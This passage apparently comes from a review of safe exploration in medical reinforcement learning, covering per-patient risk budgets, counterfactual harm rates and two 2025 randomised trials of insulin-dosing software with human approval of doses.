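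Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, decided against a crossover trial because large changes in dose "could not be ethically reversed", and because participants might keep using what they had learned about their doses even after the insulin had worn off. A crossover might otherwise have suited the trial, since diabetes is long-lasting and insulin wears off quickly. They estimated that it would have about four times the statistical power of comparing separate groups.

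### A budget for each patient

An agent that learned while treating patients would need a limit on how much worse it could do than their usual care. Earlier methods limit the average loss over all patients so far. This allows an agent to treat 99 patients well and use the accumulated allowance for a reckless experiment on the hundredth. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a separate budget for each patient:

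sum over the patient's decisions of max(V(s) − Q(s, a), 0) ≤ η

V(s) is the expected result of following the best policy known so far from state *s* onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected result of giving treatment *a* in state *s* and then following that policy. The budget is η (eta). Treatments that look better than the known policy count as zero, so a good decision cannot offset a later bad one. The program recalculates the known policy from all the data after each patient, so the standard rises as the program learns.

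Suppose the result is survival and the budget is four percentage points. An experimental dose lowers a patient's expected survival from 90% to 89%, using one point. The next lowers it from 88% to 86.5%, bringing the total used to 2.5 points. The program stops exploring once it has used more than half the budget, so it follows the known policy for this patient from then on. Stopping at half means the last experiment can use up to two points without exceeding the budget.

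If every patient's treatment began with experiments, the agent would use up its budgets early and learn little about later stages of the illness. The agent therefore records the state in which it stopped experimenting. It gives the next patient the known treatment until that patient reaches the same state, then resumes the experiment. Together, several patients provide the information that one long, riskier experiment would have. Xu and colleagues proved that an agent can learn this way while staying within every patient's budget with high probability.

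They tested the method on a sepsis simulation built from the Boston intensive-care records and on a simulation of HIV treatment. In the sepsis test, it exceeded patients' budgets much less often than two standard exploration methods. In the HIV test, its best result was about the same as ordinary Q-learning's (3.84 million versus 3.82 million on the simulation's scale), and it again broke the limit less often.

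But the proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes death. It also assumes that no single treatment can use more than half the budget, which excludes a fatal dose. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that without assumptions like these, any exploration could break the limit. The method spreads small, recoverable losses fairly among patients, but doctors would still have to remove the dangerous options beforehand. Even a small budget, such as a loss of four percentage points in survival, allows up to 40 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

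*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration* takes a related approach.

The algorithm in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) keeps the expected result of every episode above a fixed threshold, with high probability. The reward lost to this caution does not grow with the number of episodes, but it depends on how far the agent may fall below the usual policy. Halving that tolerance can multiply the bound on the lost reward by up to four.

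### Counting the people a treatment harms

A treatment can be better on average and still leave many people worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with four imaginary patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total result, 30 points, but half the time it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and halves the rate of harm.

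One method learns from patient records and compares each treatment with a default, such as medication. It lowers a treatment's reward in proportion to the harm rate, the share of similar patients who would have done better on the default. A separate measure, the harm value, also accounts for how much worse those patients did, so a stroke counts more than a headache.

The difficulty is that no patient receives both treatments at the same moment. If results follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

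Φ((average result of the default − average result of the new treatment) ÷ σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and σ is the spread of the differences between a patient's two possible results. That spread depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between the two results. Suppose the new treatment is one point better on average and results under each treatment have a standard deviation of two points:

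| Assumed correlation (ρ) | Share of patients harmed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

All four rows fit the same data. Even a perfect randomised trial would not show which is right, because it too gives only one result per patient. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

The paper tests the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With no correlation and the smallest penalty tested, the estimated harm rate fell from 26.8% to 12.2%, and the average result from 6.06 to 5.32. These estimates rely on importance weighting, which has the same weaknesses here as in sepsis research. The exact figures also deserve caution because the paper reports the same harm rate for the unpenalised policy at all three correlations tested, although the formula makes that rate depend on the correlation. Because the method compares results only at the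 same time step, it could miss the harm from a treatment that helps today but does damage next month.

### Two trials of insulin software

Two randomised trials published in 2025 tested software that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, by Ying, Fan and colleagues, studied hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Kobayati and colleagues studied people with type 1 diabetes living at home.

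| | Type 2 diabetes | Type 1 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 149 adults in three Shanghai hospitals | 84 adults in Montreal |
| Length | 5 days | 12 weeks |
| Dose updates | Daily | Weekly |
| Comparison | Doses chosen by senior specialists | The same app without automatic updates |
| Severe low blood sugar | None in either group | None in either group |
| Ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin | None in either group | None in either group |

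In the hospital trial, patients dosed by the software spent 76.4% of the time in the target range for blood sugar, compared with 73.6% for patients dosed by specialists. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to count the software as no worse than the specialists if the whole interval was above −6 points. The software met this criterion, but the trial did not show that it was better. The number of patients whose blood sugar fell below 54 or rose above 360 milligrams per decilitre did not differ significantly between the groups. One patient in the software group had a bruise from a glucose sensor.

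Kobayati and colleagues measured HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. It fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the software and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. The adjusted difference was 0.40 percentage points (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). Glucose sensors showed no significant difference in time spent in the target range, so the evidence of benefit is modest. In a later analysis of individuals, HbA1c had risen by at least half a percentage point in 2% of the software group and 21% of the comparison group.

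The software group had 22 adverse events and the comparison group had four. Twelve of the 22 were respiratory infections, and others included broken bones and an allergic reaction to an insect bite. Three events in the software group and one in the comparison group were serious, but the researchers judged that none of them were related to the study. One participant had prolonged high blood sugar because of spoiled insulin.

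These short-term results are reassuring, but the groups were too small to exclude uncommon harm. There was no severe low blood sugar among 75 hospital patients, but by the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as about 4% over five days. For the 42 people who used the software at home, the upper limit is about 7% over 12 weeks. The hospital trial also excluded people with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, who may be harder to treat safely.

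Both designs included human approval. Hospital doctors reviewed every recommendation and followed 752 of 760. In the home trial, staff had to approve any cumulative change of more than 30%, and they approved all 50 such changes without modification. Participants could also override the software, and did so for 41 of 504 recommendations. The high approval rates may mean that the advice was good, but they don't show that the reviewers would have caught bad advice. Festor and colleagues' simulated ward provides better evidence on this because it included some deliberately unsafe recommendations.

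### What the software learned during the trials

Neither paper describes its system as reinforcement learning, so these two trials are not evidence about how safely reinforcement learning explores. The hospital software used machine learning and electronic health records to calculate new doses each day. Ying and colleagues do not report whether the model changed during the trial. Reinforcement learning has been tested on people elsewhere: Frost and colleagues found three such trials among 50 studies of offline learning.

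The home software did adapt during the trial. Each week, it fitted a model of how the participant's body handles glucose to the latest sensor, meal and insulin data, then estimated which doses would have worked best. It used Bayesian statistics to combine the new data with what it had already learned about that person. It set the next week's doses between the old ones and the new estimates, and moved them closer to the new estimates when the model fit the data well. Another rule made the doses smaller if blood sugar tended to run low after meals.

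This is a cautious way to learn from one patient, and it suits insulin because there is usually time to correct a slightly wrong dose. The software chose doses that were expected to work. Kobayati and colleagues don't describe any experiments done only to gain information, or any learning carried over from one participant to the next. The trial is therefore better evidence for gradually adjusting one patient's treatment than for letting an agent explore on a series of patients.

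Doctors in intensive care have less room to correct treatment gradually, and the most important outcome is often whether the patient dies. A trial of the OVISS vasopressin rule, for example, would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the death rate from 40% to 35%. Researchers could at least test such a rule as they would a drug, because it stays the same throughout the trial.

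A policy that learns from each patient changes during the trial, so good results from an early version may not apply to a later one. In drug trials, researchers may already change planned doses in response to new data if the change follows criteria written into the protocol, and the European Medicines Agency requires a formal amendment for changes outside those criteria. A hospital could handle a learning policy similarly by keeping it fixed for one group of patients, updating it within set limits, and having a safety committee review the new version before it is used on the next group.
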